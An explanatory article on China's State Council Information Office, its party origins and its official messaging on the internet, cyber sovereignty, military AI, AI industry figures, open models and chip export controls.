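# China's State Council Information Office and Official Messaging on Artificial Intelligence

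## What is the State Council Information Office, and whom does it speak for?

The State Council Information Office (SCIO) is the name under which China publishes its white papers, which are long statements of government policy, and holds its national press conferences. The name places the office under the State Council, China's cabinet, but its staff belong to the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, which runs the country's propaganda system and has used the SCIO name since 2014. Artificial intelligence is only one of the office's many subjects, but ministries present their AI figures and plans at its press conferences, and its white papers give foreign readers the government's considered position on the internet, new technology and weapons.

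Whose position that is depends on how the party and the government are related in China. The country has a premier, ministries and local governments, alongside a party hierarchy with its own committees and departments. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, traces this design to the Leninist model that the party took from the Soviet Union in the 1920s. The two hierarchies are formally separate, but in practice the party controls the state, and in many places the same officials work for both.

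A nameplate is a second name that lets a party body act as a government office. The Chinese expression for this arrangement is "one institution, two signboards." The party commission in charge of administrative structure openly defines such an institution as having a single legal representative, leadership and staff, with one of its names for external use as the work requires. In 2023, for example, a party office took over the name and duties of the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office. In China Media Project's reading, the SCIO's government name encourages foreigners to mistake a propaganda organ for an ordinary press office, which hands out information but, unlike the Propaganda Department, has no power to discipline journalists.

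### From small group to nameplate

The office grew out of the External Propaganda Small Group, which the party set up in 1980 for publicity aimed at foreigners. It was then a bureau inside the Propaganda Department. The party dissolved it in 1988, months after the leadership had turned back to propaganda at home, and restored it in 1990, after the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests had badly damaged China's standing abroad. In 1991 the group received a government name, the State Council Information Office. In 1993 the party body behind that name became the Office of External Propaganda, a separate organ under the party's Central Committee. *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*, a note by the Czech research group Sinopsis, gives this chronology, drawing on the party's own organisational history and a doctoral thesis by the China scholar Mareike Ohlberg.

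At one point the new office had nine numbered bureaus. It organised press conferences, wrote and published white papers, oversaw foreign-language publishing and guided online news. Its Seventh Bureau handled Tibet and human rights, partly through a front organisation, the China Society for Human Rights Studies.

In March 2014 the Central Committee abolished the Office of External Propaganda and merged most of it into the Propaganda Department. The party did not announce the change. Sinopsis pieced it together from a Xinhua subsidiary's 2016 share prospectus, which referred to the "former" office, a September 2017 revision to the central government website's page on the State Council's structure, and official biographies. Guo Weimin, for instance, headed the old First Bureau until its abolition and immediately took over the Propaganda Department's External News Bureau, which appears to be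 the same unit, moved into the department. Since then the department has used the SCIO name mainly for that one bureau's work. The merger took longer in the provinces, some of which still had an external propaganda office in 2021, and one county in Sichuan hung up the old sign as late as 2019.

Reference works disagree about the office's dates, mostly because they are dating different events. Some give 1980, when the small group was founded, and others give 1991, when the SCIO name was introduced. Lingua Sinica, a site on Chinese-language media, dates the formal merger to May 2014. According to the party's organisational history, which Sinopsis cites, the Central Committee abolished the old office that March, and March is the safer date.

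The sources differ more substantially on which organisation used the SCIO name before 2014. China Media Project treats the SCIO as the Propaganda Department under another name from 1991 onward. Sinopsis is more exact. It says the department led the Office of External Propaganda, but that for about twenty years the office had its own standing and bureaucracy. A white paper from 2010 and one from 2026 therefore carry the same imprint but come from organisations with different standing. Both are party organisations, which matters most for a reader who takes "State Council" at face value.

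### Where the internet regulator came from

China's main regulator of AI-generated content began inside this publicity office. Two of the office's nine bureaus, the Fifth and the Ninth, managed the internet. In 2011 they became the State Internet Information Office, which was at first only another name for the same staff. One of its first three deputy directors, Qian Xiaoqian, was also a deputy director of the Office of External Propaganda and had once run the Fifth Bureau. The other two were vice ministers, one of public security and the other of industry and information technology.

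The new office soon gained full-time staff. In February 2014, a month before the merger, it separated from the SCIO and became the working office of a new party leading group on cybersecurity. Under its government name, it is now known in English as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The leading group became a commission with wider powers in 2018. Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, chairs it.

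Days after the March decision, Li Wufeng, an SCIO deputy director who had earlier headed the Fifth Bureau, fell to his death from an office window. In April the party's discipline commission announced an investigation of one of the bureau's deputy directors, and in 2015 several CAC officials with Fifth Bureau backgrounds moved to other posts. Sinopsis says that reading these events as a purge of the old internet managers would be speculative. The CAC inherited the task of deciding what may appear online from the SCIO, more than a lasting body of staff. That task remained at least partly within the propaganda system. In early 2021, Sinopsis described the CAC as led by the Propaganda Department, though under the supervision of Xi's commission.

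### White papers, press conferences and the people who run them

The SCIO issues white papers in Chinese and foreign languages, in the name of the Chinese government. They are not laws. Sinopsis lists both writing and publishing white papers among the tasks of the old external propaganda office, which makes propaganda officials formally responsible for writing them. A paper on arms control or the internet presumably also needs specialists from elsewhere. The Sinopsis account does not cover who these specialists are, which ministries comment on a draft, or who approves the final text. The office supervised a large foreign-language publisher, the Foreign Languages Publishing Administration, which may have handled translation. The SCIO often launches a white paper at a press conference with officials from the ministries concerned.

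The press conferences are easier to follow because the office publishes transcripts. The transcript of a typical one, held on 15 July 2026, shows how the roles are divided (*SCIO press conference on China's economic performance in H1 2026*, 2026). Shou Xiaoli, head of the SCIO's Press Bureau and its spokesperson, chaired the event. She described it as a routine release of economic data and introduced two officials from the National Bureau of Statistics, one to give the briefing and both to take questions. The statisticians provided the substance, while the SCIO provided the hall, the chair and later the transcript, whose English version is dated 25 August, almost six weeks after the event.

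How the chair chooses questions is harder to establish. A transcript shows who spoke and in what order, but not whether reporters had to submit their questions beforehand or who raised a hand and was not called on. A smooth exchange in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of how the questions were chosen.

The Propaganda Department's influence also extends beyond the SCIO's own press conferences. Under the SCIO name, it runs the national system of government spokespersons and regularly grades other departments on their performance. According to Sinopsis, the criteria are how often a department issues press releases, how it copes with sudden events, and how well it reflects social concerns and shapes public opinion. Ministry officials who face the press are therefore also addressing the Propaganda Department.

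The double arrangement extends to the SCIO's directors, all but one of whom have also been deputy heads of the Propaganda Department. The exception, Zhao Qizheng, served from 1998 to 2005. Mo Gaoyi, who took over in April 2024, held both posts, according to the Beijing News's *莫高义任云南省委书记* (2026). He left for a promotion of sorts when the party made him its chief in the south-western province of Yunnan on 24 October 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Party chiefs for provinces of Hunan, Yunnan* (2026). His removal from the SCIO seems to have been part of an ordinary transfer, since the State Council announced it on 3 November, after the Yunnan appointment. Xinhua's *China's State Council announces removal of officials* (2026), which carried the notice, named no successor.

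Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reports a further round of appointments on 27 November, which filled posts in the police and in Xinjiang but not the directorship of the Information Office. That post still appeared to be vacant in early December. It was also vacant between June 2022 and January 2023. Even when there is a director, the office's day-to-day public face is the spokesperson who chairs its press conferences.

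### Who says what about AI

No single agency speaks for China on AI. Officials at an SCIO press conference usually speak for the ministry that sent them. The foreign ministry answers foreign reporters' questions daily, including on matters that other agencies know better. On 15 September 2026, a reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development and how China assesses the risks. Guo spoke about who should be involved, saying that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

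Other agencies handle domestic AI policy. The CAC makes and enforces rules on what AI services may show the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with manufacturers, technical standards and the industry's growth. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 policy for spreading AI through industry, services and government. Their responsibilities overlap. Seven agencies, including these three, jointly issued China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, with the CAC listed first. A statement by one of these bodies about its own field is better evidence of policy than a foreign ministry statement on the same subject.

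China's leaders speak with more authority than any of them, and choose international events to do so. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. On 3 November the premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Agencies and newspapers then draw on the same phrases. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China*, from July, urged all parties to develop AI "for the positive and for good", and Guo used almost the same words in September. Such repetition is a sign of coordination and adds no independent confirmation.

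### How the message travels abroad

The outlets that carry these statements to foreign readers differ more in form than in ownership. China.org.cn, which publishes the SCIO's transcripts, belongs to the Foreign Languages Publishing Administration, which the SCIO used to supervise, and publishes in nine languages besides Chinese. Xinhua, the state news agency, supplies short reports that other outlets reprint. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, has editions in languages including Albanian, Hausa and Hebrew. It published Li's Wuzhen speech in English within a day, as *Full text of Chinese Premier Li Qiang's keynote speech at opening ceremony* (2026). China Daily is the main English-language newspaper. People's Daily, the party's paper, and Global Times, a tabloid from the same group, also publish in English.

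These outlets often republish one another's work. He Yin's *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (2025) began as a People's Daily commentary and then ran on the English pages of the party journal Qiushi, which China Daily hosts. People's Daily Online reran Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026), a collection of three experts' views on AI governance that opens with Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor of politics. The outlets also regularly publish foreign writers. In February 2026 China Daily ran Khodachek and Leksyutina's *Conflicting views* (2026), which compares Chinese initiatives with recent American policy. The editors choose which outside contributors to print, though those contributors may well believe what they write.

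Party newspapers also pay to distribute the same articles to foreign news sites through PR Newswire, a commercial press release service. The Australian Associated Press published one such Global Times article on its website with a notice that the agency had no part in creating the content. The Indonesian site Tirto also ran the release, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), under the label "PR Newswire Asia". The labels are accurate, but readers who arrive from a search engine can easily miss them.

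On 14 August 2026 PR Newswire also distributed an article very similar to that one, People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026). Their headlines and much of their content are alike, and on the two newspapers' own sites both carry the bylines of Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai. Both describe the Chinese model Kimi K3 and its 2.8 trillion parameters, compare AI governance to the ancient Dujiangyan irrigation works, and report 38 founding members in the new Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

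The English versions published by Global Times and People's Daily are nevertheless different texts. According to a note at the end of the Global Times release, the newspaper compiled and translated it from an article on the front page of People's Daily on 13 August. People's Daily's own English version is shorter and worded differently almost throughout. A discrepancy in one name suggests that two translators worked separately from Chinese. Both versions cite an official of an oversight committee at the World Intellectual Property Organization, but People's Daily calls him Danil Kerimi and Global Times calls him "Lu Zilong", apparently a Chinese name for the same man that was not converted back.

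The two papers also edited the article differently. Chen and Gu's article in Global Times opens with a long section on China's strength at home, citing patents, 600 million users of generative AI and self-reliance in chips. People's Daily drops almost all of this for its English readers and starts with a New York Times commentary. Unlike Global Times, it also quotes the Kazakh president Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio on the need for precaution. Global Times quotes the commentary's passage in which the United States treats advanced AI like nuclear weapons and China treats it like nuclear energy. People's Daily keeps both comparisons but does not say which country each one describes.

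## What do its white papers say about the internet, AI and war?

The SCIO does not appear to have published a white paper on AI alone, but it discusses AI in papers on other subjects. Its papers on the internet set out how much authority a state should have over digital technology. Its papers on defence and security treat AI as a change in how wars are fought and as a risk that needs international rules. Chinese research institutes, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also issue reports on AI that they call white papers, but these are not published in the government's name.

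English versions of a white paper can differ. In 2010 the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), an American body that monitors human rights in China, made its own translation of an SCIO paper because the English in China Daily did not seem to follow the Chinese exactly. Xinhua's English version describes the volume of posts on Chinese websites as "far beyond that of any other country," while the commission's version describes it as "hard to imagine in any other country." The difference matters little here, but it is a reason not to base an argument on one English word.

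### From Chinese territory to a rule for every state

Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state has authority over the internet within its territory. The SCIO's *The Internet in China* (2010) contains an early official statement of it: "Within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty." The paper adds that Chinese citizens and foreigners may use the internet in China but must obey Chinese law.

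Taken alone, this claim is modest, because cables, companies and users all have physical locations, and most governments apply their laws to whatever is inside their borders. In the closing part of the paper, the government goes further and describes the internet of various countries as connected but belonging "to different sovereignties." The OpenNet Initiative's *China's White Paper on the Internet and Internet Sovereignty* took the paper to mean that China wanted its "own Internet" instead of the common one.

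By 2022, when the SCIO published *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, the government was presenting sovereignty as a rule for every country. Respect for cyber sovereignty comes first among the paper's four principles, ahead of peace and security, openness, and good order. The paper says that every country may choose its own way of developing and governing the internet, and that "No country should seek cyber hegemony." The government derives all this from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. It had already set out much of the programme in a 2017 strategy on international cooperation in cyberspace, so the change is clearest when the 2022 paper is compared with the one from 2010.

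The later paper also offers foreign governments far more. It promises poorer countries infrastructure and training, and describes Chinese companies laying cables and building 5G networks abroad. It says no country's top-level domain, such as .cn, should depend on the legal demands of another state, evidently a reference to American influence over the internet's address system. It names the United States as a source of cyber attacks and theft. A Chinese cyberspace official at the launch called the paper fundamentally different from the American position, according to Global Times' *White paper details China's wisdom in cyberspace governance* (2022).

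AI is only a small part of the 2022 paper. The government mentions its use on farms, in ports and in Covid-19 diagnosis, and says that China has discussed AI standards with the European Commission and has been improving its rules on AI.

The SCIO's *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era* (2023) describes those rules. In it, the government claims that China "raised the principle of cyber sovereignty." The law professor Zhu Zheng, in *Strengthening the law-based cyberspace governance in China* (2023), called the white paper the government's first comprehensive account of its measures in the field. The white paper divides Chinese internet legislation into three periods. Until 1999, lawmakers focused mainly on computer and network security. From 2000 to 2011, they turned to internet services and content, and since 2012 they have tried to cover cyberspace as a whole.

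The paper counts more than 140 "laws" on cyberspace, but the total includes ministry rules and local measures, such as Hangzhou's interim measures on online transactions. The accompanying panel lists only six national statutes. One of the listed ministry rules governs the algorithms that recommend content to users. This is the cyberspace papers' most direct link to AI, because an AI service offered to the Chinese public is also an internet service and comes under the same authority. The paper appeared in March 2023, about four months before China issued its interim rules on generative AI.

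### The censorship objection

Critics of cyber sovereignty mainly object that it lets a government present censorship as a domestic matter in which outsiders have no say. The 2010 paper lists content that nobody in China may produce or spread, including anything that damages "state honor and interests," spreads rumours or propagates "superstitious ideas." The list ends with whatever else laws and regulations forbid. The First Amendment Coalition (2010), an American free-speech group, judged the list so broad and vague that it could cover nearly any speech Beijing disliked.

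CECC's *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010) makes the legal case in more detail. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China had signed but not ratified, lets governments restrict speech to protect interests such as national security and other people's reputations, but the restrictions must be narrow and clearly set out in law. Chinese regulations did not define terms such as "subverting state power," and the commission noted that Chinese sources quoted in a February 2010 Global Times article also complained of vague rules. Courts had punished people, including Liu Xiaobo, for criticising the government online, with little examination of the actual risk to national security.

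In 2010 the Chinese government argued that the constitution grants freedom of speech and that people were using it, citing some 220 million bloggers and more than three million messages posted a day. It also argued that countries have different concerns about internet security because their circumstances and traditions differ, and that its own methods were consistent with international practice. The 2022 paper makes a more philosophical argument: "Freedom is the purpose of order, and order is the guarantee of freedom."

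The statistics do not resolve the objection, because a count of posts leaves out what censors removed and what people decided not to write. The appeal to national differences is stronger, but sovereign equality protects a state from interference by other states without determining what it owes its own citizens. A sovereign government can also bind itself by treaty to respect their speech.

Much of what China does under this heading is ordinary regulation. The 2023 paper reports the prosecution of 129,000 people for telecom and online fraud between 2019 and 2021, and checks on 3.22 million mobile apps for misuse of personal data. But the 2022 paper also counts it as an achievement that the party's voice is "becoming the strongest on the internet in China." This is a political aim that protecting people from fraud or pornography does not explain, so it supports the critics' reading.

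### The yearly stage in Wuzhen

China has promoted these ideas every year since 2014 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. In July 2022 it turned the conference into an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing and founding members from nearly 20 countries. These include companies, institutes and individuals, so it is not a body of states like the UN. The summit's permanent theme is the slogan about jointly building a community with a shared future in cyberspace, as People's Daily noted in its review of the 2026 session.

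AI and open-source software dominated that session, which ran from 2 to 5 November. About 1,800 people from 138 countries and regions attended. At the opening, Yolanda Díaz, a Spanish deputy prime minister, asked for "open-source and inclusive AI," according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Li Qiang, the premier, promised technology transfer and opposed a "digital iron curtain," as Tao and Yin (2026) reported in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*. On the same day, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the abuse of technology, the digital divide and overstretched ideas of security. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that technology should serve people rather than subordinate them, and then repeated Li's points.

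The summit's main new document was an action initiative on "global open artificial intelligence." Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) describes 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. At Wuzhen, at least, China has fitted AI into a framework it had already built for the internet. The conference's organisers issued a similar initiative for the internet in 2020, with 20 proposals in four categories that cover almost the same topics in the same order.

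In that framework, "open" refers to model weights that anyone can download, trade in technology and shared research, but not to what people in China may read or what a chatbot may tell them, which cyber sovereignty leaves to the government. Some of the Chinese participants also raised the risks of open technology and research. Wang Jian, who directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, described balancing sharing with risk control as a test for open-source developers everywhere. Zeng Yi, who chairs the conference's AI committee, presented a report on the safety of the most advanced AI systems and the gaps in their governance, according to People's Daily.

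### AI in the defence and security papers

The SCIO's military papers discuss AI differently, as a technology the armed forces must master. *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." Until then, Chinese strategists had concentrated on "informationized" war, in which information systems link weapons, commanders and the branches of the armed forces. Intelligent warfare adds AI to these systems to help interpret information, steer vehicles and advise commanders.

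*China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, points out that the 2015 defence paper described war as moving towards informationization but did not include the further stage of intelligent warfare. The 2015 paper had already used the word "intelligent" for weapons, along with "stealthy" and "unmanned," according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. The 2019 paper used it for a whole form of war, and listed AI with quantum information, big data and cloud computing among the technologies the government was watching. The government also admitted in 2019 that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, so the passage is better read as a direction for modernisation than as a description of existing abilities.

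The next paper on this scale, *China's National Security in the New Era*, came almost six years later, in May 2025. CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* describes it as the first official policy document on national security and defence since the 2019 paper, and Xinhua (2025) called it the country's first white paper of its kind. It sets out Xi Jinping's "holistic" approach, which extends national security to cyberspace, AI, biosecurity and public health. The Diplomat (2025) drew attention to the paper's order of priorities, in which the safety of the people is the declared final aim but the "fundamental task" is "political security," meaning preserving the party's leadership and the socialist system.

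In its preface the Chinese government (2025) also opposes "overstretching the concept of national security." The complaint is familiar from Chinese protests against American technology restrictions, and the SCIO made a related one in its 2021 white paper on export controls. The complaint is awkward in a document that counts so much as security. The government could reply that defining security broadly at home doesn't harm other countries, whereas using security as a reason to block trade does. That reply is weaker where China's own security rules determine which foreign services may operate there.

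In November 2025 the SCIO published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its first general paper on arms control in twenty years. The paper covers the older subjects of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and adds outer space, cyberspace and AI, which it describes as emerging fields that need their own security rules. The SCIO's white papers had presented AI as a source of military strength in 2019, and by 2025 they also treated it as a subject for arms control.

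### Human control of weapons

China's diplomats had made the arms control argument earlier. In December 2021 the foreign ministry submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The ministry asked states, especially large powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. It also said that weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to halt them at any time. In February 2023 China published a concept paper for its Global Security Initiative, a diplomatic programme. The paper's clause on AI refers to the position papers and proposes an international mechanism with broad participation, but adds no specific limits on weapons.

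The Netherlands and South Korea launched the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the resulting "blueprint for action." At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

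None of these texts is legally binding, so signing the first and declining the others made little practical difference to China. Its reasons are uncertain. China prefers to negotiate inside the UN, but that doesn't fully explain its choices, because the Hague text was also negotiated outside the UN. The Seoul text was more concrete than its predecessor and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China is unlikely to have rejected that idea outright, because Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, affirmed it together in Lima two months later. China may be generally reluctant to accept detailed commitments drafted by others, which would fit all of these choices, but this is a guess.

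In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but could still be ordered to stop would fall outside this definition. China could therefore support a ban on fully autonomous weapons while developing most of the systems that worry campaigners. It abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

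China publishes little about its own military AI. Its armed forces have issued notices to suppliers seeking AI for uncrewed vehicles, for sorting intelligence and for advising commanders. At the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, the army displayed combat drones, large uncrewed submarines and ground robots. The parade shows that China is investing in the kinds of weapon to which its principle would apply, but not how autonomous they are or whether they work as intended. Building them does not break the principle, since a remotely operated drone is under human control. But China has not published a test for when control is sufficient, or offered any way for outsiders to check, and without these the principle excludes very little. Much of what other military powers have promised has the same weakness.

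### The June 2026 paper

The SCIO published the most recent of these documents, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), on 17 June. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented it, which suggests it was meant largely as diplomacy. The paper explains the Global Governance Initiative, Xi's 2025 proposal for reforming international institutions, and Xinhua's *China releases white paper on global governance* (2026) lists its five parts, none of which is about AI. But Orange Wang's *The white paper making China's case for new rules*, in the South China Morning Post, identified AI and outer space as the new frontiers where China was presenting itself as a champion of rule-making.

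The paper first mentions AI as a problem, saying that its misuse brings new security risks and that its governance has gaps. It later calls for AI governance to "guard the red line of security and ethics." The main passage on AI, two paragraphs in the sixth section of Part III, mostly lists Chinese initiatives, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, training for developing countries and the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The government wants the UN to play the central role. The passage ends by asking all countries to be prudent with military AI, so that people always keep control of weapons and no arms race develops. Near its end, the paper lists AI among the subjects that urgently need better governance, along with finance, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space.

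Cyber sovereignty appears a few pages after the AI passage, as the first of the same four principles listed in 2022. The government does not apply the term to AI, but it reaches a similar position through the first of the initiative's five core concepts, the sovereign equality of states, which includes an equal right to take part in making rules. This argument is easier to win abroad than the one about the internet, because a government that dislikes Chinese censorship may still want a say in how the world regulates AI.

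The paper does not mention the REAIM summits, a treaty on autonomous weapons, or China's own military AI. It cites the anniversary on 3 September 2025 for the message that "peace must be safeguarded," but leaves out the weapons paraded that day. It also does not discuss whether advanced AI systems might escape their operators' control, or propose testing such systems before release. Some of these omissions arise because a paper on all of global governance has little room for any one technology. But the same section gives specific targets and dates for climate change, while the request for human control of weapons is hardly more specific than it was in 2021.

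## How do Chinese officials describe the country's AI industry and its risks?

Chinese officials present AI mainly as a source of economic growth that the state must keep safe and under control. Much of what they say about the industry draws on AI Plus, a policy the State Council released on 26 August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

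The State Council also set targets for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The document does not specify what the percentages are measured against.

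Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took the first target to mean over 70% of people in China, but the wording could also refer to a share of firms, households or devices sold. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) put the number of Chinese who had used AI applications by mid-2026 at over 500 million, and Global Times reported 600 million users of generative AI. In a population of about 1.4 billion, that is roughly 36% to 43%, so a target for people would require hundreds of millions of new users within eighteen months. A target for new phones and computers would be far easier to meet, because manufacturers can add an AI function to every model they sell. Until the government publishes a definition, it could claim success by any of several measures.

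### The figures of August 2026

The State Council's policy also told officials to strengthen "propaganda and guidance" so that the public would support AI Plus. SCIO briefings are one way of doing this. On 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the policy's release, a delegation from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led by vice minister Xin Guobin, presented the ministry's plans for 2026 to 2030 at one of these briefings. The ministry had already given the main AI figures, for computing power, manufacturers and downloads, at an SCIO briefing on 20 July, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026).

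Xin put China's "intelligent" computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the calculations. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the total for the same machines could be nearly twice as high if measured in 8-bit. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) explained the unit to English readers but left out the precision. A Chinese-language Xinhua report in July had given the precision as FP16, the 16-bit format, and said capacity had grown 177% in a year.

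The growth rate fits the ministry's earlier figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, reported in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). It is also plausible given the figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). But all three numbers come from the same ministry, so their agreement shows only that its reporting has been consistent. An independent check would require a list of data centres with the number and type of chips in each. The total equals the theoretical capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, though a cluster of weaker chips rarely reaches its combined theoretical performance. The total also doesn't show how much capacity is used. The ministry's 71.4% rate for computing facilities refers to racks with equipment installed, and that equipment may be idle.

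The figure of nearly 200 "key" AI standards is a count of documents. Judging it would require knowing their titles and which ones are mandatory, since many Chinese standards are only recommendations. Xin mentioned standards for basic technology, applications, and safety and ethics, but did not say how many were in each group.

Yao Jun, who heads the ministry's planning department, said that over 30% of manufacturers "above the designated size" had adopted AI. This category includes fairly small companies, since the threshold is annual revenue of 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils five-year plan for new industrialization and modern industrial system* (2026). Yao did not explain what counts as adoption, so the figure might include both factories whose office staff use a chatbot and factories that run their production lines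 with AI. It also doesn't directly measure progress towards the 70% target, which concerns devices and agents.

Liu Yulin, the head of the ministry's information and communications development department, gave the figure of more than 10 billion downloads, which counts downloads of Chinese open-source models worldwide, including in China. According to China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026), which printed much of the briefing, Liu also said that a national open-source AI platform had over 11 million users and hosted more than 70,000 models. He did not say which sites or what period the 10 billion figure covers. Companies' servers often download the same model automatically and repeatedly, so downloads can far outnumber users. Xin's statement that Chinese models are the first choice of a growing number of users worldwide may well be true, but supporting it would require comparable figures for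 foreign models.

### What English readers missed

Xin divided his plans for AI into supply, applications, the business environment and safety. On safety, he promised to monitor risks, share information about them and deal with incidents. The ministry would run a database of known flaws in AI products that attackers could exploit. It would also support research on detecting deepfakes, protecting models from attack, and value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. He said the aim was for people to use and control AI. The Beijing news site Qianlong and the state television website reported all of this, and the Chinese outlet Cover News put the database in its headline.

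None of these measures appeared in the main English reports. Xinhua's long English article included the computing capacity, the standards and the ethics reviews that several cities are trying out. Its only reference to risk was a line about "strengthening risk awareness," taken from the World AI Conference in July. Xinhua's shorter English item, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), included the standards and the ethics reviews. In China Daily, Li's *Turning tech edges into growth engines* (2026) covered training chips and open-source projects but did not mention safety.

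Foreign readers therefore got a rosier account, probably because the editors treated the August briefing as an economic story. They are unlikely to have deliberately hidden the risks from foreign readers, since Beijing Daily cut the same measures from its Chinese report and kept only a passing mention of safety governance. Three weeks later, China Daily also published *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), about an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security.

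### Open models and restricted chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave officials their best example of openness. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the leading American systems at a much lower reported cost, and let anyone download it. That March a spokesman for China's parliament praised the company for sharing its technology with the world. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, named DeepSeek among China's scientific achievements and said that blockades lead to breakthroughs, presenting the model as proof that American restrictions had failed.

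Open models then became policy. In AI Plus, the State Council promised to support open-source communities and told universities to consider giving students credit for contributing to them. Xi renewed the commitment at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In September, according to IT之家 (2026), Xin promised a major effort on open-source base models, on which other developers can build. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also saw a commercial strategy in the policy, because cheap open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She said the policy might not last, because larger models cost more to train, so companies need more revenue from them, and because stronger models are more dangerous to release.

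In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, hardware that China cannot yet fully replace. The foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December China complained to the World Trade Organization. Chinese officials have repeated the accusation as the controls have tightened, and they increasingly call for self-reliance as well. At the August 2026 briefing, Liu spoke of breakthroughs in integrated circuits and of responding calmly to a rapidly changing external environment. Yao promised "extraordinary measures" to master core chip technology.

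China has also raised security objections to American chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, which the company had designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The episode complicates China's complaint about access to American chips, because by then China was discouraging purchases of some of the chips it could still get.

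China also restricts exports, and the SCIO defended the practice in a December 2021 white paper, *China's Export Controls*. The government accepted there that states may control goods with military uses, but it objected to discriminatory restrictions, double standards and the use of controls to obstruct normal trade and scientific exchange. Its later protests against the chip controls rest on the same distinction between legitimate control and abuse, so the government can in principle make them consistently while defending its own controls.

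China's actions since then fit the white paper less well. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States alone. The ban has a basis in Chinese law, which allows retaliation against a country that abuses export controls, but a ban on a single country is hard to call non-discriminatory. In October 2025 China announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, although Chinese officials had long condemned the United States for applying its own export rules to goods made in third countries. China planned to review applications case by case where the goods were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Beijing suspended both measures in November 2025 under a trade truce.

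### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or protection from accidents, and security, or protection from deliberate harm. In translating AI Plus, CSET, an American research centre, used "safety," "security" or both at its translators' discretion. The choice can change what an English reader thinks a policy is about. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, publishes the main Chinese guidance on AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Chinese names of the committee and the framework both contain *anquan*.

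The Chinese text of the 2025 national security white paper also uses *anquan* for both national security and political security. An official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore mean a model that does not invent facts, a data centre that hackers cannot enter, or a chatbot that does not criticise the party. Ji's *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears*, for instance, reports that the head of the National Data Administration discussed security and compliance alongside new property rights in data, as users rushed to adopt an AI agent.

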